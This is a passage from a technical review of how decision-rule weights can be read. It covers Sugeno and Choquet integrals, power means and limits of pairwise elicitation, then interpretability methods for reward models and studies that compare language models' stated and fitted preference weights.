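The third version is consistent as long as everyone knows that its weights are floors, but it can give misleading scores if someone enters importance weights instead. Dubois, Prade and colleagues point out in *Generalized qualitative Sugeno integrals* that if all the attributes are fully important, with weights of 1, this formula gives every option a perfect score.

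They also give an example in which a weight acts as a pass mark. Three attributes have weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.2. One option scores 1, 0.4 and 0.3, and a second scores 1, 0.5 and 0.3. Under the floor formula both get 0.5, because the floor on the second attribute raises the first option's 0.4 to 0.5. Under an alternative rule, any score that reaches its attribute's weight counts as 1, and any lower score stays the same. The first option then gets 0.4 and the second gets 1.

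Choo, Schoner and Wedley deal with this problem in *Interpretation of criteria weights in multicriteria decision making* by specifying the units and spelling out the preference comparisons behind the weights. The same approach helps here. Suppose two attributes, each scored from 0 to 1, have weights of 1 and 0.5. In a sum, accepting these weights means agreeing that a gain of 0.1 on the first attribute makes up for a loss of 0.2 on the second. In the multiplied minimum, it means agreeing that a score of 0.3 on the first is as bad as 0.6 on the second. In the floor formula, it means agreeing that a complete failure on the first brings the total to 0, while a complete failure on the second alone can bring it only to 0.5. A person could easily accept one of these statements and reject the other two.

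### From the sum to the minimum

The weighted power mean contains the weighted average and the plain minimum as special cases. Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Social Welfare Functions*, use it to model how a policymaker combines the benefits of a decision to different people. The same formula works with attributes in place of people. For positive scores and weights that sum to one, it is

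M = (w₁x₁ᵖ + w₂x₂ᵖ + … + wₙxₙᵖ)^(1/p)

When p = 1, this is the weighted average. As p falls, low scores matter more. At p = 0 the formula above doesn't work, and the geometric mean takes its place. At p = −1 the formula gives the harmonic mean, which PRISM-VLM uses. For an option with scores of 2 and 8, two opposite sets of weights give these totals:

| p | Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 | Weights of 0.1 and 0.9 |
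|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.60 | 7.40 |
| 0 | 2.30 | 6.96 |
| −1 | 2.16 | 6.15 |
| −10 | 2.02 | 2.52 |
| −100 | 2.00 | 2.05 |

The choice of weights changes the total by 4.8 points with the weighted average, but by less than 0.05 at p = −100.

To prove that positive weights vanish in the limit, let m be the lowest score and w its weight, and write p = −k, where k is positive. Taking m outside the brackets gives

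M = m × (w₁(m/x₁)ᵏ + … + wₙ(m/xₙ)ᵏ)^(−1/k)

No ratio m/xᵢ is greater than 1 and the weights sum to one, so the sum in brackets is at most 1. It is also at least w, because the attribute with the lowest score contributes w × 1. Therefore

m ≤ M ≤ m × w^(−1/k)

As k grows, w^(−1/k) approaches 1 for any positive w, so M approaches m. For m = 2, w = 0.1 and k = 10, the upper limit is 2.52, which matches the table. A weight of exactly zero still matters in the limit, because it removes the attribute from the formula.

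The weights in min(w₁x₁, w₂x₂) still affect the result because that formula applies them directly to the scores. The power mean applies them after raising the scores to the power p. Since w × xᵖ = (w^(1/p) × x)ᵖ, applying a weight w in the power mean is equivalent to multiplying the raw score by w^(1/p), which approaches 1 as p falls toward −∞. At p = −10, this multiplier is 1.26 for a weight of 0.1 and 1.01 for a weight of 0.9.

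### Learning the weights and the exponent together

If a researcher doesn't know p, the same total can imply opposite weights. Suppose the option with scores of 2 and 8 gets a total of 4. At p = 1, the weights must be 2/3 on the first attribute and 1/3 on the second. At p = 0 they must be equal, and at p = −1 they must be 1/3 and 2/3. A second option with scores of 8 and 2 would distinguish these three cases, because its total would be 6, 4 or 2.67 respectively.

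Pardeshi and colleagues study how much data it takes to learn the weights and p together, either from the totals themselves or from choices between pairs of options. For choices between options with d scores, the data needed grows roughly in proportion to d log d when the weights are unknown, and to log d when they are known. With that much data, the fitted rule will predict almost as well as the best rule in the family. The fitted weights can still be wrong, because when the rule is close to taking the minimum score, very different weights give almost the same totals and can all predict well.

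In simulations, Pardeshi and colleagues did recover the weights. They used estimates of how much 18 people involved in a food donation service, including donors, volunteers and recipients, would value sending a donation to each of hundreds of organizations. They then generated noisy data using a hidden p and weights, and tried to learn both. When p was 2.72 and the data were totals, the fitted weights approached the true ones as the samples grew and the noise fell. When p was −1.62 and the data were choices, the fitted weights again improved with more samples, but the estimates of p varied more. They suggest that changing p affects the fit less when p is negative.

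Neither simulation comes close to minimum aggregation. At p = −1.62, the two sets of weights in the table would give totals of 2.12 and 5.48, which are easy to tell apart. The results show that learning both the weights and p is practical when p is moderate, but they don't show how well it works for an evaluator who looks almost entirely at the worst score.

### Weights on sets of attributes

Real evaluators may combine attributes in more complicated ways that fall between the sum and the minimum, such as requiring safety but allowing trades between everything else. The Choquet integral can represent this by giving a weight to every set of attributes, including each attribute alone. The full set has weight 1, the empty set has weight 0, and adding an attribute to a set never lowers its weight. Marichal explains that set weights can represent interactions between attributes, which a weighted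 average can't.

The calculation has three steps:

1. Start with the option's lowest score, which every attribute reaches.
2. Take the rise from there to the next-lowest score, multiply it by the weight of the set of attributes that reach the higher score, and add the result.
3. Repeat this for each further rise, up to the highest score.

Suppose the weight is 0.3 for correctness alone and 0.1 for clarity alone. A response that scores 8 for correctness and 4 for clarity gets 4 + 0.3 × 4 = 5.2 overall. With the scores reversed, it gets 4 + 0.1 × 4 = 4.4. A response that scores 6 for both gets 6. The two single weights add up to 0.4, which is less than 1, so this evaluator values having both qualities more than the separate weights suggest.

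Researchers often summarise the set weights with a Shapley value for each attribute, which is the weight it adds to a set, averaged over every order in which the attributes could join. Correctness adds 0.3 when it comes first and 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 when it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.6. Timonin (2016), in *Choquet integral in decision analysis*, notes that the literature interprets this number as relative importance. But very different rules can have the same Shapley values:

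| Weight of correctness alone | Weight of clarity alone | Rule | Total for scores of 8 and 4 | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Minimum | 4 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Average | 6 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | Maximum | 8 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | Between minimum and average | 5.2 | 0.6 and 0.4 |

A second number, the interaction index, distinguishes the first three rules. For two attributes, it is 1 minus the sum of the two single weights, which gives 1 for the minimum, 0 for the average and −1 for the maximum.

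A designer can make safety a veto by giving a weight of 0 to every set of attributes that excludes it. Suppose safety is added to correctness and clarity, with a weight of 0.2 for safety alone and 0.4 for safety with clarity. A response that scores 3 for safety, 9 for correctness and 7 for clarity gets a total of only 3, because the sets of attributes that score above 3 exclude safety and so have a weight of 0. A response that scores 9 for safety, 5 for correctness and 7 for clarity gets 5 + 0.4 × 2 + 0.2 × 2 = 6.2, so safety and clarity partly make up for the lower correctness.

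This flexibility requires many weights. A rubric with n criteria has 2ⁿ − 2 set weights to learn, which is 6 for three criteria and 1,022 for ten. Allowing interactions only between pairs of criteria reduces the 1,022 to 54.

The formula also needs a common scale, because it sorts the scores of different attributes into one order. Timonin discusses a study that fitted a Choquet integral to Tripadvisor hotel ratings to find out which aspects mattered to different groups of travellers. The study assumed that four stars for location and four stars for cleanliness represent equal satisfaction. That assumption may be wrong, since guests might use the stars only to compare hotels on one aspect at a time.

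Without that assumption, the model has to learn the value of each star rating along with the set weights. Timonin's earlier mathematical results imply that even unlimited data can't then determine the weights unless the attributes interact enough. If they don't interact at all, the model is a sum, and changing the value scale for an attribute can cancel any change in its weight, just as a change of units can. The predictions stay the same, but Timonin concludes that statements about importance "become meaningless".

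### Comparisons that would fix the weights

In the example with a lower bound, the researcher needs an option in which the x₂ term is the lowest. An option with x₁ = 4 and x₂ = 1 may work. If its total is 0.9, w₂ = 0.9. If its total is 4, w₂ is at least 4, and the researcher can try again with a lower x₂.

If the evaluator only makes choices, the researcher can ask it to choose between this option and rivals that have x₂ = 10 and different values of x₁. Each rival's total is its x₁, so the evaluator starts to prefer the rival when the rival's x₁ rises above w₂, and this switching point gives the weight. Without noise, a pair in which the same attribute decides both totals can't reveal the weight, because the evaluator picks the option with more of that attribute.

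Determining the set weights takes more questions, although each one is simple. When scores run from 0 to 1, an option that scores 1 on every attribute in a set and 0 on all the others has a total equal to that set's weight. Six such options are enough to fix all the weights for three attributes. Ten attributes would take 1,022, and many of those options would be hard to produce, such as a perfectly clear response with no correct content.

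In the limit where a power mean becomes the minimum, positive weights have no effect on any option's score, so no comparison between options can recover them.

### Priorities about a whole decision rule

A weight can matter to a person's judgement even when no comparison within a single case can reveal it. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, prove this for some priorities about how a decision rule should behave across many cases. In their model, a person holds several priorities, each with a weight. For example, the person may want a rule to share benefits evenly and also to favour their family. They use the weighted sum of the priorities to measure how much is lost when a researcher infers the wrong rule, but they don't claim that the person prefers the rule with the highest sum.

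One of their examples has two goods and two people, a and b, with a separate decision about each good. There are four possible rules, and the egalitarian priority gives 1 to the two rules under which each person gets one good and 0 to the other two. A researcher asks who should get the first good, without mentioning the second. An egalitarian would say a if b will get the second good, and b if a will. Flanigan and Si assume that people consider every possible rule for the other cases and treat them alike. Half of those rules then favour a and half favour b, by the same margin, so the egalitarian priority cancels out.

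Suppose a is the person's relative, and the person puts a weight of 0.9 on equality and 0.1 on family. The answers lean towards a in both cases because only the family priority affects them. Any equality weight of at least 0 and less than 1 predicts the same answers once the temperature is adjusted. A researcher who fits a standard Bradley-Terry model will find only the family priority and recommend giving both goods to a. On the weighted sum, giving both goods to a scores 0.1, while an even split scores 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95.

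Proportionality, the priority that each group should get a certain share, can cancel out in the same way when the shares are equal. Unequal shares can produce misleading answers instead. Suppose there are two goods to allocate, the target is 60% for a and 40% for b, and the priority penalizes the squared gaps between actual and target shares. The penalty is 0.02 for an even split, 0.32 if a gets everything and 0.72 if b does. Choosing a reduces the penalty by 0.70 when b gets the other good, but choosing b reduces it by only 0.30 when a gets the other good. If the person averages over these possibilities, both answers favour a. A fit that treats each case separately will then give both goods to a, although an even split satisfies the priority much better.

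With the minimum, the researcher asked about the wrong options, and adding a response with a low enough x₂ would solve the problem. In Flanigan and Si's model, asking every possible single-case question any number of times would still leave the weight on equality unknown, without even a useful bound. The priority on equality cancels out because the option it favors in one case depends on what happens in the others, not because Flanigan and Si measure egalitarianism by a minimum, the benefit to the worst-off person.

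The result also depends on the assumption that people treat all the possible rules alike. A person who imagines that a already has the other good would choose b, and that choice would reflect a concern for equality. Researchers could use this by describing the other decisions in the question, which amounts to asking people to compare whole rules. If the person with a relative chooses between whole rules by the weighted sum, and prefers an even split to giving both goods to a, the weight on equality must be more than 1/3. Flanigan and Si propose asking people directly about their priorities, in their own words or through structured questions, and using the answers to interpret their choices. They leave the details to future work.

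## Feature attribution for reward models

Even when the data determine every weight, the weights describe the objective as a whole and don't by themselves explain why one response beat another. Attribution methods try to explain this by dividing one response's score, or the difference between two responses' scores, among the attributes.

### One score and one comparison

In a weighted sum, the contribution of attribute i to one score is

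wᵢ × (xᵢ − bᵢ)

where bᵢ is a baseline, the level from which the researcher measures the attribute. Suppose the average response in the original pool has 7.5 points for correctness, 450 words and a politeness of 0.9, which gives a total of 3.0. A response with 8 points, 250 words and the same politeness scores 3.6. Measured from the average, correctness contributes 0.2, length contributes 0.4 and politeness contributes nothing, which accounts for the difference of 0.6. Measured from zero, correctness contributes 3.2, politeness 0.9 and length −0.5. Length goes from the largest contributor to the only one that lowers the score, although the response and the objective are the same.

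Comparisons avoid this problem because the baseline cancels, leaving wᵢ × (xᵢᴬ − xᵢᴮ). The top contributor still changes from pair to pair:

| Response A compared with B | Correctness | Length | Politeness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points more correct, 100 words longer, 0.1 more polite | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| 0.5 points more correct, 400 words shorter, equally polite | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 1.0 |
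| Equally correct, 50 words longer, 0.2 more polite | 0 | −0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

A wins all three comparisons, but mainly because of correctness in the first, length in the second and politeness in the third. Any problem with the weights also affects these figures, so a suppressor can have a large contribution only because it cancels noise.

Researchers often want one global figure per attribute, which they can get by averaging the absolute values of its contributions. For these three pairs, the averages are 0.37 for length, 0.33 for correctness and 0.10 for politeness. If the second pair is replaced with another like the first, correctness leads by 0.53 to 0.17. Each average is the absolute weight times the average absolute difference in the attribute, so it measures the attribute's influence in a particular dataset.

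For single scores, the average contribution also depends on the baseline. Politeness and length both contribute 0.9 on average across the pool when measured from zero, although politeness barely varies. When measured from the average response, politeness never contributes more than 0.1 in either direction.

### Shapley values

Shapley values extend this idea to models that aren't weighted sums. The calculation starts with the average score in the dataset and reveals the response's attributes one at a time. An attribute's Shapley value is the average change in the expected score when its level is revealed, taken over every possible order of the attributes. *Using Shapley Values and Variational Autoencoders to Explain Predictive Models* (2021) explains that the values add up to the difference between the response's score and the average score.

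*Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) proves that, in a linear model with independent attributes, an attribute's Shapley value is its weight times the difference between its level and its mean. Revealing an attribute replaces its mean with its actual level and provides no information about the others, so its contribution is the same in every order.

Suppose correctness and length have a correlation of 0.75, with standard deviations of 1 point and 100 words, and a response is one point more correct than average but exactly average in length. Because the two attributes are correlated, the researcher has to decide whether learning the response's correctness should also change its expected length.

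If the expected length stays at the average, correctness gets 0.4 and length gets 0, as in the simple formula. If the expected length instead follows its correlation with correctness, a response this correct should be 75 words longer than average. Revealing correctness first then raises the expected score by only 0.4 − 0.15 = 0.25, because the expected extra words lower it by 0.15. Revealing the actual length adds that 0.15 back. In the other order, length adds nothing and correctness adds 0.4. Averaging the two orders gives 0.325 for correctness and 0.075 for length, which gets credit because the response is shorter than its correctness would predict.

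As with Shapley effects, the second option can give a share even to an attribute with a weight of zero. Suppose the objective counts only correctness, and a response has average correctness but is 100 words longer than average. Revealing its length first raises the expected score by 0.3, because longer responses tend to be more correct, and then revealing its correctness lowers the expected score by 0.3. In the other order, neither changes the expected score. Averaging the two orders gives length +0.15 and correctness −0.15. This happens because, when attributes are correlated, one attribute's Shapley value can depend on the weights of all the others, as the general formula in *Stabilizing Estimates of Shapley Values with Control Variates* (2023) shows.

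*Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) calls dependent features an inherent problem for Shapley explanations. But the two options serve different purposes. A writer deciding what to edit needs the first, which follows the formula, while someone trying to predict a score from partial information needs the second.

### The last layer of a reward model

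Neural reward models usually end with a weighted sum. The network converts the prompt and response into a long list of numbers, h, and the last layer calculates the score:

r = w · h + b

In the Skywork model that *reward-lens* examined, h has 4,096 entries, each with its own weight. But the entries aren't labeled with attributes, and an attribute such as correctness may be spread over many of them. Rotating h and w together would change the individual weights and leave every score the same, much as a change of units does.

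Component attribution splits the score into contributions from different parts of the network. Each of the model's 32 layers has an attention step, which moves information between words, and an MLP step, which processes each position separately. Each step adds a list of numbers to a running total that becomes h. Multiplying each of these lists by w gives 64 contributions to the score. The rest of the score comes from the initial representation of the words, also multiplied by w, and the constant b.

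Activation patching tests what happens when one component's output changes:

1. Run the model on a preferred response and a rejected one, and record what every component produces.
2. Run the preferred response again, but replace one component's output with its output from the rejected response.
3. Let all the later components recalculate, and measure the change in the score.

In April 2026, *reward-lens* compared the two methods on Skywork and ArmoRM by ranking the 64 components by the size of their attribution and again by the size of their patching effect. A rank correlation of 1 would mean the two rankings were identical.

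| | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | +0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | +0.075 |
| Mean | −0.256 | −0.027 |

For helpfulness in Skywork, the last three MLP steps had the largest attributed contributions, at 5.60, 1.90 and 0.91. The first two MLP steps and the first attention step had the largest patching effects, at 30.31, 11.53 and 6.09. The pattern was less extreme for correctness, where attention steps a quarter to halfway through the network had the largest patching effects.

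Each correlation comes from a single pair of responses, so the exact values are weak evidence about other pairs. The attribution finding is better supported, because the last MLP step was among the ten largest contributors in at least 192 of 200 pairs for each of the three dimensions in both models.

### Whether patching is the right standard

*reward-lens* treats patching as the causal measure and concludes that attribution can't replace it. It explains the disagreement between the two by redundancy. When a late component changes, parallel paths can compensate, but later layers can't recover what an early component fails to supply. Redundancy can't be the whole explanation, because the last MLP step's patching effect was close to zero even though only a rescaling of h follows it.

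The baseline may explain the disagreement better. If the 5.60 is a contribution to a single score, the last MLP step could be adding about 5.6 to both responses' scores. Swapping its outputs between the two responses would then change almost nothing, just as swapping the politeness of two equally polite responses would. Part of the disagreement would arise because the contributions are measured from zero, while the effect of a swap depends only on how the responses differ.

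Large patching effects are hard to interpret too. Preferred and rejected responses in the helpfulness set differed by 6.4 points on average, but patching the first MLP step moved the score by 30.31. An effect that large suggests the patched network was in a state that no real response would produce. The first layers also supply information about the words to every later layer, so disrupting them would probably damage the score whatever the model rewards, even if they don't compute the reward themselves.

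Patching is the right test for a claim about what happens when a particular component changes. Neither patching nor component attribution directly tests an attribute's importance, because components such as layers are not attributes.

### Directions instead of layers

An attribute may correspond to a direction in h, meaning a particular combination of its entries. A common way to find this direction is to average h over responses with the attribute and subtract the average over responses without it. If v is the result, scaled to length one, then w · v acts as the model's weight on that direction.

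In Skywork, these weights are positive for both confidence and hedging, which are close to opposites. Their directions have cosine similarities with w of 0.261 and 0.245, and *reward-lens* found that adding either direction to the network's activity raised the score. The model probably rewards something else that the two directions share, rather than both confidence and hedging themselves.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, removed directions from five reward models to see which biases would disappear. To test for length bias, they compared three answers to each maths problem: an incorrect one, a concise correct one (171 words on average) and a wordy correct one (477 words). An older model favoured the wordy answer, while several newer ones penalized it so much that they sometimes preferred a short wrong answer. Removing the direction for length reduced both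 the preference for wordy answers and the penalty against them. The same method also reduced biases related to expressions of uncertainty and the position of an answer.

The method didn't work well for sycophancy or for a preference for the writing style of particular AI models. Fein and colleagues suggest that these attributes are hard to separate from signs of real quality and from one another. If so, no single direction's weight could represent how much sycophancy affects the reward model's scores.

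Even when removing a direction works, the effect may not divide into separate contributions from its parts. In *HARVE*, Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026) found directions for several kinds of flawed response that fool reward models, such as legal answers that lack necessary caveats. They split each direction into a part shared with general writing style and a remainder, then tested removing each part and the whole direction from the last layer's weights. Across eight models, removing the style part alone lowered accuracy on these flaws by 0.81 percentage points, and removing the remainder alone raised it by 5.32. Removing the whole direction raised it by 16.67, far more than the two changes combined.

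Liu and colleagues conclude that the directions interact, but some of this would happen in a purely linear formula. For a pair of responses whose h differs by Δh, removing v takes away

(w · v) × (v · Δh)

If v is the sum of a style part and a remainder, multiplying out gives terms that combine the weight on one part with the difference in the other, and these can't be attributed to either part alone. The share of correct choices can also jump when a small change in score reverses many close comparisons.

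### A reward model with named features

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built a reward model called SARM whose last layer is easier to read. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rebuild a list of internal activations from a small number of active features, chosen from a much larger set. SARM's larger version has 65,536 features, of which at most 192 are active for any response. The score is

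r = z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ + … + zₘwₘ

where zᵢ is the strength of feature i and m is the number of features. A language model names each feature after reading passages that activate it.

One feature, labelled as harmful actions and advice, has a weight of −0.00088, and another, for calculations and programming, has a weight of +0.00080. The two may not matter equally despite their similar weights, because each contribution also depends on how strongly the feature is active, and the first is irrelevant to most ordinary questions. The labels may also be wrong. The passages that activate a feature labelled "ethical considerations" include a standard closing line inviting further questions, so its positive weight might partly reward a polite ending.

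Zhang and colleagues then picked the feature most closely associated with safe responses, multiplied its weight in the model by a constant, and compared the scores before and after. Scores rose for good responses to safety questions and hardly changed for everything else.

This shows that a developer can adjust SARM's scores selectively, which is useful. As a test of importance, it shows less, because multiplying the weight by k changes a score by

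(k − 1) × wᵢ × zᵢ

The change is zero wherever the feature is inactive, and a large enough k can make it large for any active feature with a non-zero weight. The experiment therefore confirms where the feature is active, which the researchers could have read from zᵢ without editing anything. Setting the weight to zero and counting how many choices change would better test how much the original model relied on the feature. Even that test wouldn't show how much people care about safety, or that the feature captures everything they mean by it.

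### Rewriting a response

Researchers can change an attribute in the text and score the response again, without examining the network's internals. The difference in score measures the attribute's causal effect, provided that nothing else changes.

Rewriting a text to change one attribute usually changes something else too, as Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) showed in *RATE*. They added typos to film reviews that started with a vowel, then asked a language model to rewrite reviews so that they did or didn't start with a vowel, which shouldn't affect the reward. The model also corrected the typos, without being asked. One review with typos went from −7.6 to −5.6 when it was rewritten to start with a consonant, so starting with a vowel seemed to lower its score by 2 points.

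To fix this, they rewrite the review a second time so that it starts with a vowel again, then compare the two rewrites. Both are free of typos and score −5.6, so the estimated effect is zero. Across the whole dataset, this estimate stayed near zero as the researchers added more typos, while the estimate from a single rewrite and a simple comparison of reviews with and without the attribute both drifted away from zero.

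Double rewriting works if the unwanted changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, and if their effect on the reward and the attribute's effect are additive. Both assumptions are plausible for typos but less plausible for length, because a rewriter adds content when it lengthens a response and deletes content when it shortens one.

When Reber and colleagues applied the method to leading reward models, the effect of length was much smaller than in a simple comparison. They suggest that the models' supposed bias towards long responses may mostly reflect other differences between long and short responses. Fein and colleagues found length biases in all five of their models, but several were biases against length, and they were measured on maths answers stretched to nearly three times their original length.

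### Effects that vary

In a weighted sum, changing an attribute by one unit changes every response's score by the same amount. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) found in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* that this isn't true of a more recent Skywork model. They rewrote each response twice, once with an attribute and once without it. Formatting an answer as a list raised the score by only 0.02 on a broad mixture of prompts, but by 2.30 on requests for how-to guides. A single weight fitted to the broad mixture would suggest that lists barely affect the model's scores.

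The effect can also depend on which response someone edits. In *RewardExplainer* (2026), He, Wu and colleagues trained a language model to suggest why a reward model preferred one response to another. They tested each suggestion by adding the suggested behaviour to the lower-scoring response and removing it from the higher-scoring one. Even with the best version of their explainer, both scores moved in the expected direction for only 48% of suggestions, compared with 25% if each score had moved up or down at random.

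In one example, a user asked how many legs a MacBook has, and the suggested explanation for why one response was better was that it clarified the context to avoid misunderstanding. Adding clarification to the worse response, which said that a MacBook has four legs, raised its score by 5.56. Removing it from the better response lowered the score by only 0.33, probably because the rest of that response still explained that laptops don't have legs. Neither number is the obvious choice for the importance of clarification, and their average wouldn't match the effect on either response.

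### Changing only one attribute

In another example from He and colleagues, a rewrite changed more than the intended attribute. The question was why cattle can fly, and the rewrite was meant to make the response answer directly before giving context. The original response was confused, mentioning cattle's "wings or the ability to fly" before saying that they can't fly naturally. The rewriter put "No—cattle cannot fly" at the start, and the score rose from 0.30 to 3.03. This made the response more clearly correct as well as more direct, so the increase can't be credited to directness alone. Automated judges gave the rewriting method an average of more than 9 out of 10 for making small, accurate edits, which suggests that such ratings can miss this kind of problem.

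Wang and colleagues reduce the risk by asking for minimal edits, avoiding attributes that would require major changes, and using rewriters from three companies. Agreement between the three is reassuring, but all three could still make the same unintended change, such as tidying up an argument whenever they turn it into a list.

Some attributes can't be changed in isolation, however careful the editing. A response can't become 200 words longer without changing in other ways too. The extra words could add evidence, repeat a point or apologize, and each would probably affect the score differently. Reber and colleagues accept that changing the instructions to the rewriter changes the attribute under study. A causal effect of "length" is therefore the effect of a particular way of making responses longer, and researchers need to report which one they used.

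*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) uses imperfect rewrites to train a reward model rather than test one. In its method, Crome, a language model lists the attributes that should determine quality, then rewrites responses to improve or worsen one attribute at a time. The reward model learns to prefer the better version. Because making a response clearer may also make it longer, Crome also matches some of the same pairs with an unrelated question and labels them as ties. Neither response answers the new question, so the model learns to ignore differences such as length when they don't improve the answer.

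Crome raised average accuracy on a standard benchmark by up to 5.5 percentage points over an earlier method for making reward models more robust. This is good evidence that the training method works, but not that the attributes are important, because Srivastava and colleagues assume that the listed attributes determine quality. The labels also show only which version is better, so slightly improving clarity gets the same label as correcting a dangerous error.

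## Fitted weights compared with stated priorities and with known weights

Rewriting a response shows how its score changes, but it doesn't give researchers true weights to compare with the fitted ones. To get true weights, they can train a language model to choose according to weights they have picked. They can then compare those weights with the ones fitted to the model's choices and with the ones the model gives when asked how it weighs the attributes.

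### Weights planted in a language model

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, trained OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on choices generated from known weights. They invented 100 characters, each with one kind of decision to make, such as Macbeth choosing a flat. Every option had five numerical attributes, and the researchers drew five random weights between −100 and 100 for each character. They used these weights to calculate which option each character would pick in 50 pairs, which produced 5,000 choices for training. The training data never included the weights.

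The trained models then made 50 new choices for each character, and Plunkett and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to these choices. The fitted weights correlated with the true weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models how heavily they weighted each attribute. These reports correlated with the fitted weights at 0.54 and 0.50. Reports from the untrained versions had correlations of 0.10 and −0.01, so the trained models weren't just relying on common sense.

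The models' reports became more accurate after the researchers showed the models the correct weights for half of the characters. The correlations for the other half rose to 0.74 and 0.75. For 100 new characters, where the models could rely only on their own assumptions, the correlations rose from 0.46 to 0.71 and from 0.40 to 0.70.

All these correlations are weaker evidence about importance than they look, because the planted weights can be negative or positive and much of the correlation comes from getting the sign right. A model that reported the correct sign for every weight but the same size for all of them would still have a correlation of about 0.87 with weights drawn uniformly from −100 to 100. A correlation of 0.75 or 0.84 therefore doesn't show that a report or a regression can distinguish a weight of 90 from a weight of 30. Comparing the absolute values of the weights would test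 this more directly.

### What makes the fitted weights interpretable

The experiment avoids most of the problems that affect fitted weights elsewhere. The researchers wrote the rule, so they know it is a weighted sum and which attributes it includes. The options have no other attributes, so the weights can't absorb the effect of a missing one. Each attribute has a fixed range, and the regression divides every difference by that range, so each fitted weight is the effect of a full swing across that range.

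*Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, an October 2026 follow-up, reports that the researchers also draw each attribute's value uniformly from its range, so no attribute tends to rise or fall with another. None can become a suppressor, and a regression can separate their effects with relatively few choices.

Under these conditions, several meanings of importance give the same ranking, and only the stated priority can give a different one. After scaling, every attribute has the same spread, so the attribute with the largest swing also has the most influence. Because the values are random, the weights also describe causal effects on the choice.

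For example, one character chooses between vacuum systems that differ in suction power and noise, among other things. If suction has a weight of 80 and quietness a weight of 40, an increase in suction of half its range makes up for going from the quietest system to the loudest. Suction is then more important by any of these measures, but only for options that vary as much as the ones in the experiment.

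### Good choices with poor reports

The follow-up repeated the experiment with Qwen3, a family of open models. Early in training, the fitted weights of the largest model, with 32 billion parameters, already correlated at 0.82 with the true weights, but the weights it reported correlated at about 0.25 with the fitted weights. Later in training, the two correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report its weights. Since the true weights are known, the early gap must come mainly from the reports.

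Smaller models learned to choose about equally well, but their reports didn't recover in the same way. The reports of the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters correlated negatively with their fitted weights, and the researchers can't fully explain why.

The difference seems to depend on where a model stores what it has learned. When the researchers trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of a 14-billion-parameter model's 40 layers, its reports were much more accurate than when they trained all 40. They suggest that preferences stored in early layers are available to the parts of the network that put them into words.

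They also measured which parts of the training mattered for choosing and which for reporting. The similarity between the two averaged 0.34 across 32 models with accurate reports and 0.08 across 32 with inaccurate ones. The two groups overlap, so low similarity doesn't prove that a particular model's reports are wrong.

### Naming the most important attribute

Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, studied preferences that nobody had planted in the models. They tested four families of language models, each in two settings that differed in how much the model reasoned before answering. The models chose between two drugs, two policies or two pieces of software, each with four attributes marked low, medium or high. For drugs, these were efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. After each choice, the model named the attribute that was most important to it.

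The researchers fitted a logistic regression to each model's choices on 400 problems and tested it on 100 others. The "driver" of a choice was the attribute that contributed most towards the predicted option. An attribute's contribution was its fitted weight times the difference in its levels between the options, so the driver needn't be the attribute with the largest weight.

The fitted weights predicted 80.4% of the models' choices, compared with 69.2% for equal weights. But the attribute the model named matched the driver only 61.0% of the time. The match rate ranged from 36.8% for GPT-5-nano choosing software to 85.2% for GPT-5-mini with more reasoning choosing policies. The models weren't naming attributes at random, because when the researchers replaced durability with an irrelevant attribute, such as the symmetry of the packaging, the models named it in at most 0.3% of cases.

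### Whether the reports or the fitted weights are wrong

Part of the mismatch comes from how Freedman and Toni define the driver. The formula predicts the wrong choice in about a fifth of cases, and its driver then favours the option the model rejected. A model that gives a reason for its actual choice can't match that driver. If models always name an attribute on which their chosen option is better, the match rate among correctly predicted choices is 61.0 / 80.4, or about 76%.

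This doesn't explain all of the mismatch. In another test, two models chose between hospital cybersecurity plans that had six attributes, and the researchers based the driver on the actual choice. The named attribute still matched the driver only 64.4% of the time for one model and 56.0% for the other.

Close calls account for some of the remaining disagreement. In the main experiment, the researchers also calculated drivers from the actual choices and sorted the cases by the gap between the two largest contributions. The named attribute differed from the driver in 42.0% of cases in the quarter with the smallest gaps and 11.0% in the quarter with the largest. If efficacy contributes 1.00 and safety 0.95, a model that names safety is only slightly wrong, and a small error in the weights could reverse the order.

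Two more flexible formulas matched the models' reports no better than the weighted sum did, and they picked the same driver as the weighted sum in 93% to 96% of cases, so the mismatch is probably not due to the weighted sum being too simple.

An occlusion test gives the most direct evidence. The researchers hid one attribute at a time, or set it to medium for both options, and recorded whether the model changed its choice. They looked at 314 cases in which the named attribute and the driver differed:

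| | Choice changed after altering the driver | Choice changed after altering the named attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute hidden | 59.2% | 36.0% |
| Attribute set to medium for both options | 59.6% | 30.6% |

The fitted weights were therefore better than the reports at identifying the attribute with the larger causal effect. Some of the changes probably reflect ordinary inconsistency, since two answers to versions of the same problem disagreed about 27% of the time in the main experiment. The inconsistency should affect both columns, so it doesn't explain the difference between them. The reports contain real errors, but fewer than the 61% match rate suggests.

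### Ratings of real AI responses

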